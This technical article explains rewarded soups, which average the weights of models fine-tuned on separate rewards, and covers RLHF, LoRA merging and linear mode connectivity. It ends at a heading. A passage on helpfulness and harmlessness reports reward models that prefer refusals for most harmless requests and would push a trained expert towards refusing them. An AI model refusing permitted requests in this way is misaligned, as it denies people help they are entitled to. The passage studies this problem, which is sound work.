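# Rewarded soups: interpolating the weights of models fine-tuned on separate rewards

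## What a rewarded soup is and the problem it addresses

A rewarded soup is a family of neural networks. A developer makes one by fine-tuning several copies of a single pretrained model, each on a different measure of quality, and then averaging the copies' weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Changing the proportions of the average changes how the resulting model behaves, without further training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues introduced and named the method in *Rewarded soups* in June 2023. It is meant for cases where several criteria conflict and no single balance suits everyone.

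Suppose a pharmacist and a school use the same assistant. The pharmacist wants complete, short answers and has little use for warnings. The school gives the assistant to twelve-year-olds, so it wants caution first and does not mind length. Both ask which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The assistant could list the combinations in three lines, or it could give fewer details, explain the danger at length and tell the reader to fetch an adult. Suppose the short answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.5 for harmlessness and 0.8 for brevity, and the careful one scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 (the numbers are invented). The pharmacist weights the three criteria 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives the short answer a weighted score of 0.83 and the careful one 0.57. The school weights them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so it prefers the careful answer, which scores 0.79 to the short answer's 0.61.

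A developer who trains one model has to decide, before either customer arrives, which of these answers it will tend to give. The pharmacist can still write "be brief" in the prompt, but how far the model follows such a request also depends on training, so the developer has chosen that too.

### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for producing outputs from inputs. A language model is a policy that takes in text and produces text. A *reward* is a number that scores an output on one criterion. Some rewards come from a fixed rule, such as a word count. No such rule exists for qualities like helpfulness, so developers train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer.

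Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the first model against the second. An early and clear case is summarisation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better, and released almost 65,000 such comparisons. Their reward model $r(x,y)$ takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$. In training it minimises

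$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the summary that people liked gets the clearly higher score. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusted the policy towards summaries that scored well. It worked: labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate examples.

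The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score alone may end up exploiting its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. So the quantity that the policy maximises usually has a second term. Stiennon and colleagues used

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy now gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability before reinforcement learning began. The subtracted term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the log ratio over the policy's outputs. If an output has become ten times more likely than it was at the start, the log ratio is about 2.3. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Rame and colleagues used for summaries, the penalty lowers that output's reward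 by about 0.12. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty applies to the model's outputs and doesn't directly limit how far the weights move.

The same experiment also shows how a single score can hide a trade-off. The trained models wrote longer summaries than before, and when the researchers controlled for length, the preference for these summaries over the references dropped by about 5%. Whether a longer summary is better depends on how the reader values coverage against conciseness, but every user of the model got the balance that the labellers preferred on average.

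### Why one model fixes the balance

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary RLHF as, in effect, maximising an unweighted sum $r_1+r_2+\dots+r_n$ of qualities annotators generally like, such as being informative and being kind. This sum doesn't account for a reader who wants the opposite of what most annotators want.

Even when a developer makes the weights explicit, choosing them is hard. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the usual practice a "semi-blind manual process", in which an engineer guesses at a combined reward, trains, looks at the behaviour, adjusts the guess and trains again. They object that the engineer sees only the few combinations tried, and that the people affected by the outcome never see the alternatives. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict,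 because doubling the weight on one objective need not double what the policy achieves on it. When preferences change, the engineer has to retrain the policy.

The alternative is to produce the good compromises first and choose among them later. One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every reward and strictly higher on at least one. The good compromises form the *Pareto front*, the set of attainable trade-offs that nothing dominates, where no reward can rise without another falling. Neither of the two answers about cleaning products dominates the other, but both would dominate a third answer scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so no customer who gives every reward a positive weight should want it. Nobody knows the true front for large networks, since a better starting model or more data would push it outwards. Rame and colleagues therefore define the front as the best trade-offs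 that a given fine-tuning procedure can reach.

The standard way to trace the front is scalarised multi-objective reinforcement learning, or *scalarised MORL*. The developer fixes a weighting $\mu=(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N)$ of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and trains a policy to maximise the weighted sum of the rewards:

$$\theta^{*}(\mu)=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i R_i(\theta).$$

$R_i(\theta)$ is the average score on reward $i$ of the policy with weights $\theta$. Each weighting of the rewards needs its own training run, and the number of weightings grows quickly with the number of rewards. In steps of 0.1, there are 66 ways to divide a total weight of 1 among three rewards and 1,001 ways to divide it among five. A coarser grid needs fewer runs, but small changes in preference can require quite different policies, so the grid may have no suitable policy for preferences that fall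 between its points.

### The recipe

A rewarded soup replaces the grid with one training run per reward.

1. Starting from one shared model, train $N$ *experts*. Expert $i$ has weights $\theta_i$, and its training uses reward $R_i$ only.
2. Average the experts' weights with *mixing coefficients* $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$, which are non-negative and sum to 1:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\theta_i.$$

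3. Choose $\lambda$ afterwards, for the use or user at hand, and run the single model that results.

Each weight in the network is averaged separately. If a weight is 0.20 in the helpfulness expert and 0.26 in the harmlessness expert, it is 0.215 in a soup with coefficients 0.75 and 0.25. The result is one model of ordinary size, whereas an *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several models, has to run all of them for every answer.

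The requested weighting $\mu$ describes how much somebody wants each reward to count, while $\lambda$ sets how much each expert contributes to the averaged weights. Setting $\lambda=\mu$ is a natural first guess, and Rame and colleagues found it close to the best choice in an image-captioning test. But the two need not be equal. A neural network is not linear in its weights, so mixing three parts helpfulness expert with one part harmlessness expert need not produce helpfulness and harmlessness in that proportion.

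For the pharmacist and the school, the developer would train three experts and then average their weights into two soups. To serve a third customer, the developer would need to average the weights again and perhaps run some test prompts.

With large language models the experts are often not full copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and training only a small addition to it:

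$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the *rank* $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original at the first step of training. Adding $BA$ into $W_0$ after training gives a model that runs exactly as fast as the original. Rame and colleagues trained such *LoRA adapters* for their language experiments on LLaMA-7b, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters.

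### Where the idea came from

It is surprising that averaging works at all, because two networks can perform equally well with quite different weights, and the point halfway between them may be useless. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders and measured the error of the models on the straight line between the two results. When the copies began training separately at the very start, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing in all but the smallest network. When they separated a little later, after 3% of training for one common network, the error no longer rose. Frankle and colleagues called two networks *linearly mode connected* if the highest error on the line between them is about equal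 to the average of the two networks' errors.

Fine-tuning begins long after such a point. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. They found clear barriers between models trained from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, used this to get better models. Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the models' weights instead. They built a soup from 72 versions of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, by adding models one at a time and keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The soup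 reached 81.03% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 80.38% for the best single model. The gap was wider on five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images, at 50.75% against 47.83%.

Rewarded soups take their name and the averaging of weights from model soups. A model soup combines models fine-tuned on the same objective with different hyperparameters, with the aim of producing one model that generalises better than any of them. A rewarded soup instead combines models fine-tuned on different objectives with the same hyperparameters. Its averaging coefficients, which are usually equal in a model soup, can be adjusted to move the model from one trade-off between the objectives to another.

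Rame and colleagues tested whether averaging models trained on different rewards differs in practice from averaging models trained on the same reward. They fine-tuned an image-captioning model twice on BLEU, a score that favours captions whose words all appear in the human-written ones, and twice on ROUGE, which favours captions that include most of the words in the human-written ones. Averaging two models with the same reward mainly reduced the effect of chance in individual runs and covered only a small part of the trade-off between the scores. Covering the whole trade-off required averaging models with different rewards. The two methods can be combined by first averaging the runs within each reward and then averaging across rewards.

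In October 2023, Jang and colleagues extended the approach to stated user preferences, including direct opposites such as concise and very informative answers. They trained one policy per preference and merged the policies only when someone asked for a combination.

### The condition a soup has to meet

Frankle and colleagues had a single error to watch. A rewarded soup has several rewards, and each of them has to survive the averaging. Rame and colleagues accordingly restated linear mode connectivity as an inequality, which should hold for every reward $k$ and every choice of $\lambda$:

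$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The left side is the averaged model's score on reward $k$. The right side is the average of the experts' separate scores on that reward, in the same proportions. Mixing the weights must therefore do at least as well on every reward as mixing the scores. Suppose the helpfulness expert scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and the harmlessness expert scores 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. An equal mix then has to score at least 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.60 on harmlessness.

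Other definitions in the literature are looser. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) require only that the loss along the line not rise much above the loss at the worse of its two ends. An equal mix with a helpfulness of 0.45 would meet that standard.

Rame and colleagues call the inequality a working hypothesis. They prove that it approximately holds in a simplified setting, where the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights, and otherwise rely on experiments. In their summarisation tests, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy, the soups lay above the straight line between the two experts.

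The inequality sets a lower bound, so a soup can satisfy it without being on the Pareto front. The paper's second, stronger hypothesis is that the soups reach the front. In the example, an equal mix that scored 0.66 and 0.62 would satisfy the inequality, but it would still be worse than a scalarised MORL run with equal weights if that run scored 0.75 on both.

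## Choosing the rewards and training one expert for each

Rame and colleagues train one expert per reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Every run starts from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and uses the same prompts, the same algorithm and the task's default settings, so only the reward differs. If two experts also differed in learning rate, for example, their weights would differ for reasons unrelated to the rewards, and those differences would go into the average too.

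### The training runs

For their language experiments in 2023, Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7b fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. They used PPO to train a LoRA adapter for each reward. The learning rate was 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, the batch size 128, the LoRA constant α 16 and the dropout 0.05, so training randomly ignored 5% of the adapter's inputs at each step. Outputs were between 16 and 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The strength of the KL penalty, β, was 0.05 for summaries and 0.2 for the other tasks.

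| Task | Prompts | Reward models | β | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Reuters articles | One for completeness, one for faithfulness to the article | 0.05 | 2 |
| Reddit summaries | Reddit posts | The same two | 0.05 | 1 |
| Technical answers | Stack Exchange questions | Two for adequacy of the answer | 0.2 | 1 |
| Film reviews | IMDB reviews | The same two as for technical answers | 0.2 | 1 |
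| Assistant | Questions from HH-RLHF, a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness | Four for adequacy of the answer | 0.2 | 1 |

For technical answers, film reviews and the assistant, all the reward models score whether an answer is adequate, and they differ only in their architecture and training. These experiments show that experts trained with different reward models for the same quality can be blended, which is weaker evidence that blending works for qualities that conflict. The assistant test had no helpfulness expert or harmlessness expert, though its prompts might suggest otherwise.

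In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (November 2026), Karouzos and Aletras trained LoRA adapters on four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. One public reward model scored helpfulness. Another scored harm, and they reversed the sign of its score to get harmlessness. As a baseline for their own method, they built a soup by merging the two adapters that were each trained on a single reward.

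They replaced PPO with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and scores them, then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Training makes responses with above-average scores more likely. Because of the division, the scale of a reward model's scores doesn't affect how strongly the KL penalty restrains its expert. In PPO with a KL penalty, if one reward model's scores are ten times larger than another's, the same penalty weight β restrains its expert only a tenth as much.

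### Similar rewards blend better than opposed ones

Rame and colleagues found that soups did best, relative to scalarised MORL, when the rewards were similar. Their clearest evidence comes from image captioning. BLEU1 compares single words, BLEU4 compares runs of four words, and METEOR also accepts synonyms. They judged how similar two scores were by whether training on one also raised the other. By that standard, BLEU4 is closer to ROUGE than BLEU1 is, and METEOR is the outlier, since training on it made the other scores worse.

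The soups followed the same order. They were clearly better than the MORL runs with BLEU4 and ROUGE, about equal with BLEU1 and ROUGE, and worse with BLEU1 and METEOR.

Image generation showed the same pattern. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, on two reward models for visual appeal. One, *ava*, was trained on ratings of photographs, and the other, *cafe*, on ratings of real-life and manga images. Fine-tuning on *ava* also raised the *cafe* score. A soup with 10% or 20% of the *cafe* expert scored higher than the *ava* expert on both rewards, and the soups as a whole were better than MORL. They also tested a third reward, from a detector that estimates how likely an image is to be safe for work. The detector flagged low-quality images less often, so its reward conflicted with the other two. With all three rewards, MORL scored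 higher than the soup.

The pattern comes from only five combinations of rewards, and the researchers judged how similar the rewards were from the same experiments whose results they used similarity to explain. Still, the pattern plausibly arises because opposed rewards push the weights in different directions, so the experts end up further apart and the models between them are less likely to work well. The bound that Rame and colleagues prove for quadratic rewards also loosens as the rewards become less alike.

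When rewards conflict, averaging the experts equally can also bring little or no improvement over the starting model. In another test, a model had to draw a box around the object that a phrase described, and three experts were trained for accuracy on small, medium and large objects respectively. Training for small objects made the model worse on large ones, and an equal average of all three experts performed about as well as the starting model. A MORL run on all three rewards did no better, so averaging may not be the cause. The soup was still useful for someone who cared mostly about one size.

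Picking rewards only for their similarity would be a mistake, though, because two experts trained on nearly the same reward blend smoothly but differ little. A pair of rewards is useful when customers really differ on them and a decent compromise exists.

### How helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard pair of rewards for language models, and they conflict even before anyone trains a policy. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on human comparisons from HH-RLHF. For each combination of six small starting language models and three random seeds, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both.

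The single-objective models ranked responses in nearly opposite ways. One of the tests, XSTest, includes requests that a model should refuse and others that only look dangerous. The figures below give the percentage of comparisons in which each kind of reward model scored the right response higher, on XSTest and on a separate set of dangerous requests.

| Trained on | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | Dangerous requests, should refuse |
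|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 | 0.2 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 41.6 |

The mixed model is a reasonable compromise on XSTest, but elsewhere it lost much of what the separate models had learned. Among responses that at least one single-objective model scored correctly, the mixed models correctly scored 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

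Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the models. They identified the neurons most active on each kind of data and found that the helpful and harmless models shared about 50% of them, compared with 30% by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in a mixed model cut its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed model, once from the helpful model and once from the harmless one. The two changes tended to move accuracy on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks this tendency was close to zero, so the evidence for a direct clash comes only from the harmlessness tasks.

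This is a reason to keep the two reward models separate when making a soup, as the method already does. Tanwar and Atanasova trained no policies, so their results don't show whether policies trained on these reward models will average well. The results also raise a concern about the individual experts, since a reward model that prefers a refusal for 94% of harmless requests will push its expert towards refusing them. In the running example, the school's soup would then include a model inclined to refuse the question about cleaning products, when the school wants a careful answer.

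A reward's name can mislead in other ways. Several tests of helpfulness use answers that look good but miss the instruction. Models trained for harmlessness did far better on these tests than models trained for helpfulness, scoring 74% against 23% on one of them. It is therefore worth running a reward model on examples of the behaviour in question before using it to train an expert.

### Rewards with no room to rise

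That check would also catch a reward that is already near its maximum. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, measured harmlessness as one minus the highest probability a public toxicity classifier gave any kind of toxic language. The model already scored 0.999 before training. The classifier detects insults and threats, so polite instructions for something dangerous can score almost 1. An expert trained on this reward would have almost nothing to learn, and including it in a soup would mostly dilute the other experts.

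Rame and colleagues ran into a similar problem with captions. Their starting network had already been trained with reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a score that gives more weight to distinctive words. Training on CIDEr a second time improved neither CIDEr nor any other score. They therefore used the starting weights as the CIDEr expert, which is a sensible way to include such a reward without more training.

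A reward can have a strong effect on training even if every response gets the maximum score at the start. Lu and Jiang's conciseness reward was 1 if a response was shorter than the average of all responses so far in training, and 0 otherwise. Before the first step there was no average, so every response scored 1. After training on conciseness alone, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of zero on competition mathematics problems, compared with 0.535 after training on accuracy alone and 0.134 after training on the clarity of the layout alone.

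Lu and Jiang studied joint training, where the same three rewards with equal weights brought accuracy to only 0.359. Separate experts might avoid this interference between rewards, but merging them could also give low accuracy. An equal soup of the three would satisfy the inequality for linear mode connectivity with an accuracy of just 0.22, the average of the experts' scores. Lu and Jiang did not merge these models, so the real figure could be higher. The conciseness reward is too narrow because it gives full credit to short wrong answers. Giving credit only to short correct answers would produce an expert that is more useful in the soup. The interference also depends on the model. With a newer one of similar size, most of the joint training methods improved all three objectives.

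### The shared start has to be a trained model

The experts must share a starting point, but two experiments with simulated robots suggest that this is not enough. Rame and colleagues trained one humanoid expert to run in a risky style and another to run in a cautious style. The risky reward was speed alone, and the cautious reward was speed minus a penalty on the size of the movements. The soups between the two experts satisfied the inequality by doing better than the average of the experts' rewards. A MORL run that weighted the two rewards equally did slightly better than the soups.

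Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, tried the same method on MO-Cheetah, a simulated runner that has to balance speed against energy use, and it failed. Two scripted teachers compared clips of the robot's behaviour. One weighted speed at 0.6 and energy use at 0.4, and the other did the reverse. The researchers fitted a reward model to each teacher's choices, trained one policy on each model, and averaged the policies' weights. The table gives the total reward per run under each teacher's true weighting, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

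| λ (share of teacher B's expert) | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 ± 549 | 1,485 ± 360 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 ± 42 | 636 ± 28 |
| 0.5 | 820 ± 65 | 498 ± 44 |
| 0.6 | 896 ± 180 | 546 ± 119 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 ± 299 | 1,548 ± 195 |

The equal mix earned about a third of what the mixes at 0.2 and 0.8 earned, for both teachers. Adikari and colleagues give no returns for the two unmixed experts, so we can't check the inequality itself. But they do report results for their own method, which trains a set of policies for different compromises. Its best compromise scored 4,886 on a scale that counts the worse-off teacher twice as much as the other, and the same formula gives about 605 for the equal mix. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from the best runs and the second from averages, but that difference is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap.

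Opposed rewards are an unlikely cause, since the teachers' weightings were close. The two studies differed more in their starting points. Rame and colleagues first trained the humanoid for 500 million steps on a default reward, with a movement penalty between those of the two experts. Both experts began as competent runners, and each trained for another 100 million steps. Adikari and colleagues write that their two policies shared an initialisation, but don't say that it was a trained policy. Their pre-training stage is for collecting varied experience for later use. If the two policies began from the same random weights, the poor result is consistent with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding of barriers between image models trained that way.

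This is the most likely explanation, and Adikari and colleagues also point to the need for fine-tuned models that stay in one connected region. But the experiments also differ in their algorithms and rewards. One used PPO and fixed reward formulas, while the other used soft actor-critic and learned rewards. Repeating the cheetah test from a policy that can already run would show which difference matters.

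Developers who fine-tune a language model always start from trained weights. LoRA adapters add a small random element, since matrix $A$ starts at random, but this seems harmless. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model twice by the same method with different seeds. The two weight updates pointed in quite different directions, yet averaging the two models' weights gave a model about as good as either. Both runs had the same objective, so this doesn't test experts with different rewards.

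### Why the experts should share a training method

Nikolich and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether different training methods change a model in different ways. They trained one model with six methods, using mathematics solutions written by a stronger model. Besides plain imitation, four of the methods matter here. RIFT imitates the solutions but weights each by its reward, while an offline version of GRPO weights each by how it compares with other solutions to the same problem. DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of solutions to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

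To look for barriers, the researchers mixed pairs of trained models and measured the loss on the correct final answer. They found no barriers in the pairs they tested among models trained with imitation, RIFT, DFT and offline GRPO. When they mixed the RIFT and DPO models, the loss rose steeply once DPO's share passed one half, which they called a sharp barrier. The same thing happened with a second model.

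The evidence is weaker than it seems. The losses reported for the RIFT–DPO line are 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64. The last is the DPO model's own loss, so no reported mixture had a higher loss than the DPO model. Under the looser definition in Song and Zheng's survey, this would not count as a barrier. The DPO model was also the most accurate of the six, scoring 93.5% on a set of school mathematics problems where the others scored 87% to 88%. Its loss was high because the researchers measured how likely the model was to give the bare answer straight after the question, and the DPO model tends to reason at length first. Its correct solutions to a harder set of problems were about 5,100 characters long, compared with 1,100 for the model trained by plain imitation.

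The DPO training also used a learning rate a tenth as large and about a fortieth as many examples. When Nikolich and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold for a single method, the update changed direction as well as size. So the study can't separate the effect of DPO from that of its settings, and it did not measure any rewards along the line. A developer who trains all the experts can avoid this problem by using one method with the same settings for each. It arises mostly when combining adapters that other people have already trained.

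### How long to train

Longer training could also push the experts too far apart to average. Rame and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of passes through the data, from two to four for news summaries and from six to twelve for captions. The soups still performed well, and the researchers concluded that averaging requires only a shared pretrained start. Their own results with opposed rewards suggest that this conclusion is too strong. One doubling on two tasks also doesn't establish what would happen in a run ten or a hundred times longer. A developer who trains for that long can save checkpoints and test an equal mix at each, which takes no extra training and would show when the experts stop blending.

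## Averaging the weights and why it can work

Merging trained experts takes one pass through their weights, with no data and no further training. For full copies of a model, the weighted average can also be written as a change to the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, because the coefficients sum to 1:

$$\theta(\lambda)=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i(\theta_i-\theta_0).$$

A soup is therefore the starting model plus a fraction of each expert's changes. Suppose training for helpfulness raised one weight by 0.04 and training for harmlessness did not change it. An equal soup raises that weight by only 0.02, even though training for harmlessness did not lower it.

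The outputs tend to change gradually with the coefficients. Rame and colleagues show summaries of a news story about vigilantes in Malawi who hunted suspected vampires. The completeness expert's summary mentioned the killings and the no-go zones that followed, and the length limit cut it off mid-sentence. The summary from a soup with 40% weight on the faithfulness expert gave a death toll of nine and still mentioned the no-go zones. The faithfulness expert alone wrote "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The researchers also measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability. It moved between the experts' values as the coefficients changed, so averaging had not damaged the writing.

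### Averaging LoRA adapters

With LoRA adapters, the developer multiplies each expert's two factors together and then averages the products:

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_iB_iA_i.$$

This assumes that all the adapters have the same $\alpha$ and $r$. Otherwise each product keeps its own scale inside the sum. The average of $N$ products can have a rank of up to $Nr$, so an adapter may need rank 16 to hold the exact average of two rank-8 adapters. If the developer adds the average into $W_0$, the rank doesn't affect the model's size.

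Averaging the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately keeps the rank at $r$, but it is not the same as averaging the products $BA$. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, let $A_1=B_1=1$ and $A_2=B_2=-1$. Both products are 1, so the two adapters change the model in exactly the same way, and the average of the products is also 1. But the averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0 and the change shared by both adapters is lost.

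In general, separate averaging gives

$$\Big(\sum_i\lambda_iB_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j\lambda_jA_j\Big)=\sum_i\lambda_i^2B_iA_i+\sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_i\lambda_jB_iA_j.$$

In an equal soup of two, each expert's own update now counts for a quarter instead of a half. The rest consists of cross terms, which combine one expert's $B$ with the other's $A$ and which neither training run produced. They are harmless if the experts share $A$, since both methods then give the same result. But many pairs of factors have the same product, and *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) points out that independently trained adapters can settle on differently oriented factors that cancel when averaged.

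How much this matters in practice varies. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), a study of LoRA merging, combining the factors separately typically lowered average performance by over 10%. *Mostly Reading* (2026) notes that such comparisons can confuse the effect of the cross terms with that of shrinking each adapter's own update. With the shrinking corrected, the cross terms still lowered scores by about ten points on eight vision tasks. They did not clearly lower scores for adapters trained on documents, where the merge with cross terms scored 0.009 higher on fill-in-the-blank questions (95% interval −0.020 to 0.038).

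Some researchers do average the factors of reward-trained experts. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, did this with libraries of 16 to 29 experts, and simulated users preferred merges fitted to their own choices over equal merges. Both kinds of merge used the same operation, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging the products would have worked better. A developer has little reason to risk averaging the factors, because the exact average of the products takes little computation. If the adapter must stay at rank $r$, a truncated singular value decomposition gives the closest matrix of that rank. *Latent Merger* (2026) uses this as a strong baseline, and in the document tests of *Mostly Reading*, cutting the average back to rank 8 lowered the study's measure of retention by at most 0.034.

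### Averaging weights approximates averaging predictions

One explanation for why soups work is that they behave like ensembles. If two experts have similar weights, averaging their weights gives almost the same output as averaging their predictions. Let $\lambda$ be the second expert's share, so that $\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2$. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the model's output on input $x$, such as the scores (*logits*) that a language model converts into next-token probabilities.

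A first-order Taylor expansion approximates each expert's output by a straight-line extension from the soup. The first expert lies at a distance of $\lambda(\theta_1-\theta_2)$ from the soup, and the second lies at $-(1-\lambda)(\theta_1-\theta_2)$, so

$$f(x,\theta_1)\approx f(x,\theta_\lambda)+\lambda\,\nabla f(x,\theta_\lambda)^{\top}(\theta_1-\theta_2),$$

$$f(x,\theta_2)\approx f(x,\theta_\lambda)-(1-\lambda)\,\nabla f(x,\theta_\lambda)^{\top}(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

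To form the ensemble, multiply the first line by $1-\lambda$ and the second by $\lambda$, then add them. The gradient terms cancel, which leaves

$$(1-\lambda)f(x,\theta_1)+\lambda f(x,\theta_2)=f(x,\theta_\lambda)+O\big(\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2\big).$$

The error grows with the square of the distance between the experts. In a model with one weight and output $f(\theta)=\theta^2$, experts at 1 and 1.2 have an average output of 1.22, while the averaged weight gives 1.21, an error of 0.01. For experts at 1 and 1.4, the two values are 1.48 and 1.44, so doubling the distance quadruples the error to 0.04. Rame and colleagues add that similar outputs should receive similar rewards, provided the reward changes smoothly with the output.

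This argument shows only that a soup resembles an ensemble. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give a reason to expect the ensemble itself to be good. If training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ finds the best possible policy for reward $R_i$, that policy is

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_i(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

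Raise each expert's probability to the power of its requested weight $\mu_i$ and multiply the results. The exponents add up, and because the weights sum to 1, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ appears exactly once:

$$\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{\mu_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\mu_iR_i(x,y)\Big).$$

This is the best policy for the weighted reward, which no expert was trained on. The result is exact for whole responses. Shi and colleagues approximate it by combining the experts one token at a time, which amounts to averaging their logits. A soup of nearby experts approximates that average with a single model.

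Each approximation can introduce error, and an ensemble avoids the error from averaging weights by combining the models' predictions instead. In the captioning test with BLEU1 and ROUGE, Rame and colleagues found that ensembling the two experts did better than the soup. They did not consider the comparison fair, however, because ensembling doubled the computation needed for each caption. Shi and colleagues trained three language model experts from LLaMA2-7B, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and weighted the rewards equally. Combining the experts' predictions gave an overall reward 12.8% higher than the soup's, but all three experts had to run for every token.

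A study of driving simulations found the opposite. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model that predicts how vehicles move into two experts. One learned to cause collisions with the vehicle under test, and the other learned to drive realistically. At any given level of aggression, averaging the experts' weights produced more realistic driving than averaging their predicted paths or their scores for possible destinations.

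Nie and colleagues explain this with an approximation for models judged by squared error. If $L$ is the expected loss, $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two experts' predictions and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, then

$$L_{\text{soup}}-L_{\text{ensemble}}\approx\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2-\frac{d^2L_{\text{soup}}}{d\lambda^2}\right).$$

The ensemble gains when the experts' predictions differ, and the soup gains when the loss curves upwards steeply along the line between the experts. If the predictions were linear in the weights, the loss would still curve upwards, but the two gains would be equal and the soup and the ensemble would be identical. The soup does better than the ensemble only if the curvature exceeds that level. Nie and colleagues measured rewards that bulged above the straight line between the experts and attributed the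 soup's advantage to this, but a bulge alone isn't enough. Their driving results do show that averaging weights can beat averaging outputs, though an average of two sensible paths may also be a poor path, which is less of a problem for next-token scores.

### Quadratic rewards with the same curvature in every direction

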